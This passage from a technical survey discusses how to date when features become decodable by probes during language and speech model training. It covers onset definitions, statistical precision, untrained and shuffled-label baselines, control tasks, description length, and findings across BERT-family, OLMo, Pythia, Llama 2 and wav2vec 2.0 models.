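The table compares two features that develop at the same pace, one starting at 0.80 and the other at 0.20. The baseline of 0.82 stands for a simpler model's score.

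| Definition of onset | Starts at 0.80 | Starts at 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| First above a baseline of 0.82 | step 2,200 | step 21,700 |
| 50% of the improvement | step 6,900 | step 6,900 |
| 95% of the maximum | step 8,000 | step 27,400 |
| 95% of the improvement | step 30,000 | step 30,000 |

Only the shares of the improvement give both features the same date.

Another approach is to fit a smooth curve and read the onset from it. de Heer Kloots and colleagues fit a sigmoid:

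$$f(x) = \frac{a}{1 + e^{-k(x - b)}} + c$$

The curve rises from *c* to *c* + *a*, reaches the halfway point at *x* = *b*, and completes 95% of the rise at *b* + 2.94/*k*. Fitting it averages out some noise and estimates onsets between checkpoints, but assumes a single, steady rise. *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch* (2024) reports that learning curves for words pause at a plateau that corresponds to each word's overall frequency, and so fits a double sigmoid. *A Systematic Assessment of Language Models with Linguistic Minimal Pairs in Chinese* (2024) finds that scores on many grammatical tests dip at around 100 million tokens and then recover, and adds a term for the dip. Both studies measured the models' own predictions rather than probe scores, but probe scores can also fall during training. When the form of the curve is unknown, *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning* suggests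 a moving average or a generalised additive model, which fits a flexible smooth curve.

If a score crosses the threshold more than once, the study should report both the first and last crossings. In one older OLMo model, Yang and colleagues' measure of what controls the answer changed sign repeatedly before it settled.

The final definition dates a feature to the first checkpoint where its probe score exceeds a baseline. de Heer Kloots and colleagues compared their Dutch speech models with a model trained on non-speech sounds. In the model they plot, most features passed that baseline at about 10,000 steps, and the two grammatical ones at about 25,000 and 50,000. These dates mark when training on speech starts to help more than training on other sounds, which can be long after a feature first becomes decodable.

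The baseline has to be chosen carefully. The probe in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* has 25 possible answers, but in some experiments only six appear in any one prompt. Guessing among all 25 gives 4%, and guessing among the six gives 16.7%, so a probe that scores 10% beats the first baseline but not the second. In one analysis the probe scored above 16.7% at the first checkpoint, so we can conclude only that the onset came before that checkpoint.

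### How precisely a test set can date an onset

For *n* independent test items and a true accuracy *p*, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{400}} \approx 0.018$$

when *p* is 0.85 and *n* is 400. A 95% confidence interval extends about 0.035 either way, which is a large part of a rise from 0.80 to 0.90. Words from the same sentence aren't independent, so 400 words from 40 sentences may give a considerably larger error.

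Scores of 0.85 and 0.86 on 400 test items are too close to show which of two checkpoints is better. With separate test sets of that size, the standard error of the difference is about 0.025. Using the same items at both checkpoints reduces it, because differences in item difficulty cancel out. If the two probes differ in correctness on only 20 of the 400 items, the standard error drops to 0.011, which is still larger than the 0.01 difference in scores.

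The error in the onset is roughly the error in the score divided by the slope of the curve. Halfway through the exponential rise from 0.80, the score gains 0.005 per thousand steps, so a standard error of 0.018 gives an onset error of about 3,600 steps. At 95% of the improvement, the curve is ten times flatter and the error is around 31,000 steps, as large as the onset itself. The halfway point therefore gives a much more reliable date than a point near the ceiling.

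Taking the *first* crossing also biases the date towards early steps. Suppose a score stays one standard error below the threshold for ten checkpoints, with independent noise at each. The chance that at least one crosses by luck is 82%. If the rule requires three crossings in a row, the chance is about 3%. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* uses a three-checkpoint rule in one of its definitions. Noise from a shared test set is less independent, so the stricter rule has a smaller advantage than in this example, but it is still better.

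To get an interval for an onset, the researcher can resample the test sentences many times, recomputing the curve and finding the onset each time. The independent re-implementation in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* gives such an interval for the lag between the onset in the probe's curve and the onset in the curve for the model's answers. The estimated lag is a factor of 1.15 in training steps, but the interval runs from 0.79 to 1.63, which includes 1, so the order of the two onsets is unknown. Resampling doesn't account for the researcher's choice of test items. When Yang and colleagues repeated a test with new items, the point at which accuracy crossed chance moved from about 1.5 trillion tokens to 1.8 trillion.

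### Why the order of features can change

Which of two features appears first can depend on the type of threshold used to date them. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* shows this for tasks that models perform directly, without a probe. It ranked the tasks by onset in each model and correlated the rankings between pairs of models.

| Threshold | Mean rank correlation between models |
|---|---|
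| Accuracy of 50% | 0.86 |
| Accuracy of 80% at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 |
| 50% of the model's own maximum | 0.53 |
| 80% of the model's own maximum | 0.50 |

The paper's explanation is that a weak model can reach half of its own low maximum early without being able to do the task. Fixed thresholds have a different problem because some tasks never reach them. The paper puts all of these tasks in one group after the last checkpoint. If two models fail on the same tasks, those tasks come last in both orders, which can raise the correlation.

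A fixed threshold also mixes the speed of learning with the difficulty of the task and its ceiling. Wang (2026), in *Coupled Scaling*, writes the error on a task as a floor *L*∞ plus a term that shrinks with training, *Cx*^(−α). The error reaches a threshold ε at

$$x = \left(\frac{C}{\varepsilon - L_\infty}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

A difference in *C*, α or the floor can reverse the order of two tasks. For example, with *x* in thousands of steps, feature A might have *C* = 0.6, α = 0.5 and no floor, while feature B has *C* = 0.44, α = 1 and a floor of 0.09. Feature B would then reach 80% accuracy first, at step 4,000 against 9,000 for A, but feature A would reach 90% first, at step 36,000 against 44,000 for B.

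Errors in the labels can create such a floor. de Heer Kloots and colleagues took their grammatical labels from an automatic tool with a documented accuracy of 95% for parts of speech and 88% for the links in parse trees. Even a probe that recovered the true trees perfectly would fail to match many of those labels. With a fixed threshold, these errors alone would make syntax appear later than parts of speech, or not at all.

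The amount of labelled data for the probe has a similar effect. With 50,000 examples, a probe can detect a faint direction that it would miss with 500, so a feature with plentiful labels tends to get an earlier onset. Training every probe on the same number of examples removes the most obvious imbalance. A further test is to halve that number and check whether the order of onsets stays the same.

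Wang reanalysed the task curves from *What do Language Models Learn and When?* to test whether the evidence for a shared order depends on the measure. He asked whether models agree more on the order of a composite task and its own components than on the order of that composite and unrelated simple tasks. Agreement was 0.029 higher for the composite's own components when measured by the area under each learning curve, but 0.068 lower when measured by the step of steepest improvement. Both uncertainty ranges included zero.

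Within a single run, switching from steps to tokens or log steps can't change which of two scores crossed its threshold first. It can change a fitted sigmoid, because a curve that is symmetric in log steps isn't symmetric in steps. It can also change averages over runs. Suppose feature A appears at step 1,000 in one run and step 9,000 in another, while feature B appears at step 4,000 in both. The average onset of A is step 5,000, later than B. Averaging log steps instead gives step 3,000 for A, earlier than B.

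## Baselines and controls that separate learning from the probe's own work

Even when a probe's score starts to rise at a well-dated point in training, it is unclear how much of the score reflects what the model has learned. Some of it may come from the input, which already determines the answer, and some from the probe, which learns from thousands of labelled examples.

### Information and ease of extraction

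Training cannot add information about a label to the hidden states. For a sentence *S*, its hidden states *R_t* at training step *t* and a label *T*, the data-processing inequality gives

$$I(T; R_t) \le I(T; S) \quad \text{for every } t$$

If a sentence can be recovered from a network's hidden states, those states contain as much information about a word's label as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues proved this for BERT under a mild condition. With perfect probes, the gap between BERT and a word-level baseline would be the information that the sentence adds about a word's label once the word is known. That quantity is a property of the language, so it would be the same for any network whose hidden states preserve the sentence.

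Most people who use probes care instead about how easily a simple probe can extract the information. Pimentel and colleagues' own experiment shows why that matters. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, a set of static word vectors, in eleven languages, training 50 MLP probes for each estimate and keeping the best. BERT did better in only five of the languages. In Turkish, the best probe left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about a word's part of speech with BERT and 0.23 bits with fastText. In theory BERT can't do worse, because its hidden states determine the word and therefore the word's fastText vector, but the probes had too little data to learn that mapping.

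What the argument lacked was a definition of ease. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had just proposed one. Choose a family 𝒱 of allowed probes. Let *H*_𝒱(*T* | *R*) be the lowest average of −log *p*(right label) that any probe in the family can reach, and *H*_𝒱(*T*) the lowest it can reach without seeing the hidden state. The usable information is

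$$I_{\mathcal V}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal V}(T) - H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid R)$$

If 𝒱 contains every possible function, 𝒱-information is ordinary mutual information. If 𝒱 contains only linear predictions with Gaussian noise of fixed size, 𝒱-information is *R*² multiplied by the variance of the target. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which carries as much information as its plain text but is useless to a reader who can't break the code. Decrypting the message adds no information but makes what is already there usable.

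Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) apply the same distinction to checkpoints in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. Mutual information can stay constant from one checkpoint to the next while usable information rises. A linear probe's curve tracks only the information that a linear reader can use. Computation by random layers can also make information easier to use, so a study has to measure how much was usable before training began.

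### Untrained and input-only baselines

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. Using standard analyses of the time, they found brain regions that predicted social emotions. The paper warns that probing can likewise produce plausible findings on networks with random weights.

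*Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses step 0 of the checkpoint series as the untrained baseline and compares every later score with it. On three sets of number comparisons, the probe already scored between 0.86 and 0.89 at step 0, probably because it learned a value for each number from the number's own token. A high score later in training therefore doesn't show that the model compares the numbers. Step 0 is only one draw of random weights, so it is worth probing a few other freshly initialised networks to see how much the baseline varies.

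Some published baselines are only partly untrained. Hewitt and Liang, for example, kept ELMo's trained word vectors and put a random recurrent layer on top. The gap in probe accuracy between that baseline and ELMo measures what training contributed to the layers above the word vectors. The gap between step 0 and the final checkpoint also includes what the word vectors learned, so it will usually be larger.

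A second baseline leaves the network out and fits the probe to the raw input or to static word vectors. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) uses both baselines on a model that learns an arithmetic function of base-8 numbers, fitting the same classifiers to the trained encoder's states, a random encoder's states and the input digits. Early in training, the leading digit of the function's value was easier to read from the trained encoder than from the random one, and its score kept rising long after the model had mastered the task near step 44,000. But other relevant quantities were readable well above chance from a Pythia model with random weights. The paper concludes that decodability on digit tasks can't count as evidence of learning without both baselines.

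*FactoryBench* (2026), a test of how well language models understand industrial machines, reports a case in which the baselines account for a probe's entire score. A probe on a pretrained model detected faults in a signal with an accuracy of 0.83. A probe on the raw signal also scored 0.83, and one on an untrained network scored 0.84. The pretrained model's own answers were right 37% of the time, which is below chance.

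Neither baseline tests whether training on any data at all would have helped. To test this, researchers need a model trained on unrelated data, such as the non-speech sounds used in the Dutch speech study.

### Two cases where the untrained baseline changed the conclusion

In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2026) probed a network that builds molecules through known chemical reactions. Its training rewarded drug-likeness, a standard score computed from a molecule's structure. They fitted linear probes for eleven properties to the network's vectors for 32,054 molecules. *R*² was 0.996 for molecular size and 0.59 for drug-likeness, and the probe for halogens had a perfect AUROC. With random labels, the classification probes performed no better than chance.

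The researchers then ran the same probes on an untrained copy of the architecture. Drug-likeness scored 0.581 in the untrained copy and 0.586 in the trained network, a gain of 0.005. The largest gain was 0.036, for flexibility, and the probes read molecular size slightly better from the untrained copy. Only the trained network generates good molecules, so training had clearly changed it, but these probes could not detect what it had learned.

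A S and colleagues also compared the network with standard chemical descriptors, which are computed without a network. The descriptors predicted drug-likeness better by 0.026 when they split the molecules at random, but the network led by 0.019 when they kept molecules with the same core structure, or scaffold, on one side of the split. Someone with only the second result might well have wrongly credited the network with learned chemistry. They used one random initialisation and did not repeat the untrained baseline on the scaffold split, though a gain as small as 0.005 is unlikely to become important with another seed.

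The second case gave more mixed results. In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) gave eight language models engineering sketches written as text, with all statements of the geometric constraints removed. One linear probe took the pooled vectors of two elements as input and classified the relation between them, such as parallel or tangent. Another took the mean over all elements and classified the whole sketch as under-, well- or over-constrained. The scores are macro F1.

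| | Relation between two elements | Status of the whole sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| Linear classifier on raw numbers | 0.372 | 0.384 |
| Boosted trees on raw numbers | 0.697 | 0.695 |
| Untrained models | 0.475–0.546 | 0.676–0.690 |
| Pretrained models | 0.678–0.720 | 0.718–0.739 |
| Gain from pretraining | 0.174–0.220 | 0.041–0.051 |

Pretraining added about four times as much to the relation score as to the status score, most of which was already available from random weights. The pretrained scores alone would suggest that the models represent the status of the sketch slightly better than the relations within it. The boosted trees show that the raw numbers contain both answers, so pretraining only put the relations into a form that a linear probe can read. Liang and colleagues compared both tasks at the layer where the pretrained relation score peaked, which favours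 relations a little, but that choice is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

When Liang and colleagues prompted the models to name the relation in the same pairs, macro F1 was between 0.028 and 0.344, against 0.683 to 0.725 for the probes. Mistral-7B answered "coincident" 99.8% of the time. Correcting for each model's bias toward particular answer words raised the range only to 0.142–0.380. After fine-tuning on 400 labelled pairs, three of the models reached 0.637 to 0.699. Fine-tuning can change the hidden states as well as how the model turns them into answers, so this doesn't prove that the models already encoded the relation but failed to output it.

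### Shuffled labels and grouped splits

Shuffling the labels of the training items breaks every link between label and input. A probe fitted to the shuffled labels should score at chance on held-out items, and a higher score indicates a fault in the procedure, such as test items that leaked into the training set. Passing this check is only weak evidence that a probe measures learning. In the molecule study, probes fitted to shuffled labels scored at chance, but the probes fitted to the real labels still provided no information about training.

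Liang and colleagues subtract the shuffled-label score from the real one and call the difference selectivity. Their selectivity values range from 0.558 to 0.597, about 0.12 below the real scores, so the subtraction does little more than remove the chance level of 0.125. Hewitt and Liang use the same name for a different quantity, which is based on a much harder control.

Shuffling also can't show whether a probe succeeds by recognising test items that are near-copies of training items with the same label, because it destroys that advantage along with everything else. Keeping related items on the same side of the split addresses this. Liang and colleagues did so with pairs from the same sketch. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) held out one whole type of scenario at a time for its written vignettes. It also fitted a classifier to weighted word counts from the text, and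 the hidden states did not clearly beat this baseline in every model and layer.

The right group to hold out isn't always obvious. *Learning to Read Out* kept each pair of numbers on one side of the train/test split, but the same number could still appear in a training pair and a different test pair. If a probe can learn a value for each number, the split should hold out individual numbers instead.

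### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang designed the control task to measure how well a probe can memorise. For part of speech, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary, in proportion to how common the 45 real tags are, and gave every occurrence of the word that tag. "Walk" might always be an adverb. For parse trees, they randomly assigned each word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. No linguistic knowledge helps with such labels. The probe has to identify the word and look up its answer. Then

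$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real task}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control task}}$$

Suppose a probe labels 940 of 1,000 test words correctly on the real task, and 700 correctly after it is refitted to the control task's arbitrary tags. Its selectivity is 94 − 70 = 24 percentage points. Now suppose 950 of the test words also occur in the training set, and guessing is right for a tenth of the other 50. A probe that memorised the tag of every training word would get 950 + 5 = 955 right on the control task. If it also got 940 right on the real task, its selectivity would be 94 − 95.5 = −1.5 points.

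Selectivity, a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, can be negative. On ELMo's first layer, an MLP probe identified the syntactic heads of 92.3% of words but scored 93.0% on the control task, for a selectivity of −0.7. For part of speech, the linear probe's selectivity was 26.0 and the MLP's was only 4.5, although the two tagged words almost equally accurately. Dropout, the usual way to restrain an MLP probe, did not reliably improve its selectivity.

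The measure also changed the comparison between layers. These are the results for a linear probe on part of speech, with the control accuracy worked out from the other two columns where necessary:

| Hidden states | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random layer on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

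Probes on layer 2 are barely more accurate than probes on the random layer. Their selectivity is 10.8 points higher, but 10.5 of those points come from lower control accuracy. Hewitt and Liang infer that probes on layer 2 can't rely as heavily on word identity and so must use something the model learned. That seems right, but what the model learned may be modest. A model that grouped words by their most common part of speech, ignoring context, would also make individual words harder to identify while keeping accuracy on the real task high. The same could happen between checkpoints, so a study should plot both accuracies along with their difference, and ideally score ambiguous words separately.

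Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity favours probes that memorise badly, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. They also point out that a lookup table with no learned parameters solves the control task as well as anything can. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity is misleading. Its probe prompts the model instead of fitting a classifier to hidden states. This probe reached 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task, which made it look like the least selective probe, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels is due to the probe alone, since the model's representations can help too.

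These objections are reasons not to choose a probe by selectivity alone, but they matter less when the probe is fixed and the question is whether memorising could explain its score. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) used the selectivity check to rule out six apparent successes at decoding the colours of objects. Those probes ranked the right colour in their top ten more than 82% of the time, but they did so by relying on how common each answer was.

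The arbitrary labels need to be based on whatever shortcut the probe might take, which won't always be word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching in states from early positions succeeds more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels beat this second control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other.

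Mao and colleagues train OLMo checkpoints further with random rewards, which carry no information about the right answers, and measure how much the models improve at arithmetic. Checkpoints from the main phase of training improved little, but some runs from the next phase improved greatly. Because the method changes the weights, it measures what a checkpoint can do after a little more training rather than what its hidden states contain.

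### Description length

A probe's accuracy doesn't measure how much work the probe did to reach it. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this work by the fewest bits Alice needs to send Bob the labels when both already have the hidden states. A probe that predicts the labels well reduces the bits needed to send them, but Bob doesn't have the probe, so the total must also account for it.

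In the online version, Alice sends the labels in blocks that end at items *t*₁ < *t*₂ < … < *t_S* = *n*. She sends the first block without a probe, at log₂ *K* bits per label for *K* possible labels. Both of them then fit the same probe to the labels sent so far, and she uses it to encode the next block. The total is

$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

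where *p_θᵢ* is the probe fitted to the first *tᵢ* items. A probe that needs few examples starts saving bits early, so the total is short.

Take 16 words that are either nouns or not, sent in blocks of 2, 2, 4 and 8. Suppose the probes give the right label these probabilities at two checkpoints:

| Block | Early checkpoint | Bits | Late checkpoint | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words 1–2 | no probe | 2.00 | no probe | 2.00 |
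| Words 3–4 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.70 | 1.03 |
| Words 5–8 | 0.60 | 2.95 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Words 9–16 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| Total | | 7.54 | | 4.23 |

The last probe is equally accurate at both checkpoints, so a curve of final accuracy would be flat. But compared with the 16 bits needed to send all 16 labels without a probe, the labels compress by a factor of 2.1 at the early checkpoint and 3.8 at the late one.

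Voita and Titov tested this on Hewitt and Liang's tasks with a large MLP probe. On ELMo's first layer, accuracy was 97.5% for part of speech and 91.9% for the control task's arbitrary tags, while the code lengths were 96 and 515 kilobits. On the word vectors below that layer, the probe was more accurate on the arbitrary tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but their code was longer (302 kilobits against 173). Across ten probe designs, accuracy on the word vectors was higher for the arbitrary tags eight times, but their code was never shorter. A second version of the code, which includes the probe's weights directly in the length, gave similar results. This version also pruned the probe during training. When the probe was trained on ELMo's first layer, its two hidden layers of 1,000 units each shrank to 55 and 35 units for part of speech, but only to 272 and 260 for the control task.

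Description length still needs an untrained baseline. On another set of part-of-speech labels, encoding the labels took 462 kilobits using ELMo's word vectors, 294 using random layers on top of them and 192 using the trained first layer, so the random layers alone saved 168 kilobits. The length also depends on the number of items, their order and the block sizes, so these have to stay the same across checkpoints. With Voita and Titov's eleven blocks, measuring description length requires ten probe fits instead of the one needed for accuracy, which adds little compute for linear probes.

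### Correlated features and the encoding probe

A probe can also succeed by reading a different feature that the model has learned. In English, "the" nearly always attaches to a later noun, so a probe that can read parts of speech will recover many links of a parse tree from a model that encodes no trees. Similarly, a probe for part of speech can succeed by reading word identity, and a probe for belief states can succeed by reading the model's prediction of the next token.

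Subtracting the rival's score is the obvious correction, and it can go wrong. Suppose a label carries 1 bit of uncertainty, and a probe can use 0.6 bits from a static word vector, 0.6 bits from the hidden state and 0.9 bits from both together. The subtraction gives 0, although the hidden state adds 0.3 bits to what the word vector provides. *Conditional probing* (2021) measures this addition. It fits one probe to the baseline *B* joined to the hidden state *R*, and another to *B* joined to zeros:

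$$I_{\mathcal V}(R \to T \mid B) = H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid B) - H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid B, R)$$

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reverse the direction of prediction. Their encoding probe is a linear regression that predicts the hidden state from known features of a word or sound. Its score, *UV*, is the share of the hidden state's variance left unexplained, or 1 − *R*². They fit the regression with all features, remove one group, refit it and record how much *UV* rises. If part of speech adds no information beyond the word itself, removing it will not change *UV*, even if part of speech is easy to decode from the hidden state.

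Suppose *UV* is 0.50 with all features, 0.53 without syntax, 0.62 without word meaning and 0.75 without either. Then 0.03 of the variance is explained only by syntax and 0.12 only by word meaning. The two together explain 0.25, so the other 0.10 is variance that either group could explain, and it is not attributed to either.

In BERT and two versions of the speech model wav2vec 2.0, removing syntax raised *UV* even when static word vectors stayed in the regression, so word identity can't fully explain the syntax that probes find. Removing the word vectors raised *UV* more in all three models. The syntax group included part of speech as well as grammatical relations and tree depth, so the result doesn't show how much of the effect comes from tree structure, which splitting the group would test.

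The method also measures different features on the same scale. An ordinary probe on wav2vec 2.0 identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, yet the sounds explained more of the variance in the hidden states than the speaker did. In the top layers of a version fine-tuned to recognise speakers, probes could still decode sounds, but the sounds explained almost none of the variance. Shen and colleagues caution that a feature group's contribution depends partly on how many dimensions describe it, and that a linear regression misses nonlinear relationships. A feature that explains little variance may also strongly affect the model's output.

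### Which controls to repeat during training

The raw-input and untrained-model baselines each need only one round of fitting as long as the probe, labels and split stay the same, because neither changes as the model trains. Control tasks need repeating at every checkpoint because word identity can become easier or harder to read during training. Conditional and encoding probes also need repeating at every checkpoint, since the balance between correlated features can shift. Shuffled labels should give chance performance throughout training, so testing them at a few checkpoints is enough to catch a fault.

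| Alternative explanation | Control | When to run it |
|---|---|---|
| Random layers already make the feature readable | The same probe on untrained networks | Once, with several seeds |
| The feature is readable without the network | The same probe on raw input or static word vectors | Once |
| Any training would have made the feature readable | A model trained on unrelated data | At matching steps |
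| The procedure leaks labels or has another fault | Shuffled labels | At a few checkpoints |
| The probe recognises near-copies of training items | A split that keeps related items together | Fix once, use at every checkpoint |
| The probe memorises a label for each word | Control task and selectivity | Every checkpoint |
| The probe succeeds only with many examples | Online description length | Every checkpoint |
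| The probe reads a correlated feature | Conditional probe or encoding probe | Every checkpoint |

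## What has been found in models of text and speech

The main studies of text and speech models each used only some of these controls, and they used different methods to determine when a feature appears in training, so their results can disagree for reasons that have little to do with the models. Most find that probes can detect properties of single words earlier in training than relations between words. They disagree about when probes can detect topic and word meaning.

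### Grammar early, facts late

Saphra and Lopez trained their recurrent model on 227 million tokens of Wikipedia. They compared it with separate networks that predicted a label for the next word, such as its part of speech, instead of the word itself. To compare two sets of hidden states, they kept the dimensions that carried 99% of each set's variance, then searched for directions along which the two sets correlated. A correlation of 1 was not realistic, since even a second language model with the same design and training text, but different starting weights, correlated with the first at no more than about 0.64.

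The recurrent layers correlated most with a network trained to predict part of speech, less with networks trained to predict word-level meaning labels, and least with one trained to predict which of 100 Wikipedia articles a word came from. The topic correlation also took longest to level off, and the paper concludes that the model learns part of speech before topic. The evidence about topic is weak, because the topic network's correlation with the model stayed below that of a control network trained on shuffled topic labels.

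Probes on transformers gave clearer results. In RoBERTa, the grammar scores reached 97% of their maximum within 200,000 steps, before the model finished its first pass through the training text at about 361,000 steps.

Liu and colleagues also ran tests without a probe, which use only the model's own predictions. The model took 36% of training to reach the same threshold at scoring the grammatical sentence of a pair above the ungrammatical one. It took more than half of training on most tests of facts and common sense, such as filling in "You can use ___ to bathe your dog", and it made no lasting improvement on many of the reasoning tests. A probe trained on labels has an advantage over a test without one, which could explain part of the gap between grammar and facts. But the sentence pairs were also tested without a probe, and the model still reached the threshold on them well before it did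 on most of the fact tests.

The order held when they retrained the model on 12 gigabytes of Wikipedia articles, news or stories, and when they varied the amount of text from 4 to 36 gigabytes. Tripling the amount of Wikipedia text hardly changed the final scores, but adding news and stories to it raised them and sped up learning. In a pilot, they also tried MLP probes. These scored so well on the untrained model, in some cases close to their maximum, that their curves could not have shown much learning.

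### The first 20,000 steps

Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023), in *Subspace Chronicles*, looked more closely at the start of training. They probed five MultiBERTs runs up to step two million. Many scores had nearly stopped rising by step 20,000, the first released checkpoint after step 0, so they reran the early part of each run and saved 29 more checkpoints. Across nine tasks, they trained 2,610 probes. Each probe was a linear classifier that took a learned mixture of layers and labelled one token at a time, without pooling.

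Most of the gain came between steps 1,000 and 10,000, and the tasks then separated:

| Task | Course of the F1 score |
|---|---|
| Part of speech, topic | Above 90% of the final score by about step 10,000 |
| Type of link between a word and its head | Levels off around step 100,000 |
| Which expressions refer to the same thing | Levels off around step 100,000 |
| Names of people, places and organisations | Still rising after step 100,000 |
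| Sentiment, inference between sentences | Early rise, then a small second one after step 100,000 |
| Question answering | Close to guessing for most of training |

The probes for part of speech and for shared reference both scored above 60% on random weights. A probe that starts with a high score tends to reach this kind of threshold earlier, but shared reference still took about ten times as long as part of speech, so starting scores can't explain the whole order in which features reached it.

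The later steps improved scores for some labels more than others. Determiners and pronouns levelled off by step 10,000, while nouns kept improving. Among names, scores for people and organisations kept rising long after those for times and numbers had stopped. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues point out that the late labels belong to open classes, where the model keeps meeting new words. Links between clauses also came late, at around step 100,000, perhaps because they depend on words further away.

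### What changes after the scores level off

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also measured description length, using the version that counts the probe's weights. By this measure, part of speech kept getting easier to extract after its F1 score stopped rising.

They then compared the probes' subspaces by the angles between them, which run from 0° for identical directions to 90° for perpendicular ones. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, each probe's subspace turned by about 45° from one checkpoint to the next, and at the end of training it still turned by 5° to 20°. Subspaces for the same task at the same step were more than 80° apart in different runs, even though the probes relied on similar layers. The starting weights seem to determine which directions a feature occupies, but have much less effect on its depth in the network.

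The angles between tasks also changed. Probes for part of speech and for link type read similar directions at step 0, more similar ones between steps 10,000 and 100,000, and less similar ones by the end. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues conclude that related tasks share information during the steep phase and specialise later. The overlap at step 0 can't come from anything the model has learned, so only the later rise and fall is evidence about training. The initial overlap probably arises because both probes start from word identity, and a word like "the" nearly always has the same part of speech and the same kind of link.

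Orhan and colleagues found full separation between word meaning and syntax in a fully trained Llama 2 model with 40 layers. They compared a 200-dimensional subspace for each and measured an overlap between 0.038 and 0.042, on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). This is about what chance would produce, since two random subspaces of that size in the model's 5,120 dimensions would overlap by 200/5,120, or 0.039.

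Some information becomes harder to decode during training. *Model Internal Sleuthing* covers 25 models and follows two of them, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B, across checkpoints. Its linear probes use the last token of each English word to predict either the word's inflection, from eight categories, or its lemma, from several thousand. Inflection was easy to decode throughout, and most of its rise in selectivity came in the first few checkpoints. Lemma accuracy was highest early in training and then tended to fall, while lemma selectivity slowly rose.

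The last two trends can both be true only if accuracy on the arbitrary control labels fell faster than accuracy on lemmas. Those labels depend on the exact word form, so the models seem to have lost more of the difference between "walk" and "walked" than of the difference between "walk" and "jump". Selectivity for lemmas stayed close to zero in the finished models, though, so the probe was still relying mostly on word identity. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which finds features without labels, likewise reports detectors for particular tokens early in the training of Pythia-1B and more abstract ones by four billion tokens.

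These checkpoints don't show when inflection first appears. The earliest one for OLMo-2-7B is at step 5,000, after more than 20 billion tokens. By comparison, a MultiBERTs model's part-of-speech score is already near its final value by step 10,000, after at most 1.3 billion tokens.

### One probe for vowels, meanings and trees

Orhan and colleagues applied their extended structural probe to Pythia and Llama 2 models and to Wav2Vec 2.0, a speech model that learns by filling in masked stretches of audio. They had a speech synthesiser read the text aloud, so both kinds of model received the same 16,622 parsed sentences and the same nouns. An automatic aligner located each word and speech sound in the recordings. A less accurate aligner gave lower scores, so the speech results are probably slight underestimates.

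| Best correlation in any layer | Wav2Vec 2.0 | Pythia 1.4B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vowels, by articulation | 0.75 | – | – |
| Nouns, by meaning | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Words in a sentence, by syntax | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

The vowel score was only 0.2 before training. Models trained on music or environmental sounds scored poorly, and so did models trained on French, though the larger French models scored higher than the smallest English one. The vowel structure therefore depends on training on speech, and largely on English speech.

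Linking each word to its neighbour already gives a correlation of 0.58 on newspaper text, so the syntax score of 0.76 is less impressive than it looks. The control models, trained on music, environmental sounds and French, also had fairly high syntax scores. Orhan and colleagues therefore correlated the probe's distances with the chain of neighbours as well as with the true tree. The two correlations were similar for the control models, but the tree fitted better for the English models, which is good evidence that the English models encode more than word order.

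The same controls undermine the result for meaning:

| Training audio | 30M parameters | 94M | 315M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental sounds | 0.044 | 0.065 | – |
| Music | 0.080 | 0.070 | – |
| French speech | – | – | 0.126 |
| English speech | 0.080 | 0.104 | 0.147 |

At the smallest size, a model trained on music matches the English model, even though it had no chance to learn that a dog is an animal. The large French model reaches 86% of the large English model's score. Besides shared words, as in "dog" and "hunting dog", the models could be using shared endings or word length. The remaining advantage for English is at most 0.034, based on one model of each kind, while even the smallest Pythia model scores 0.118.

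Orhan and colleagues offer a second test as evidence that the English model has some knowledge of meaning. They classified each noun by its nearest neighbours in the hidden states, and the English model beat a control on 167 of 187 large categories, by about 0.1 in F1 on average. But a model trained on English is also better at recognising English sounds, so it should be better at detecting a word that several nouns share, such as the "dog" in "hunting dog". Repeating the test without nouns that share a word would help separate this explanation from knowledge of meaning.

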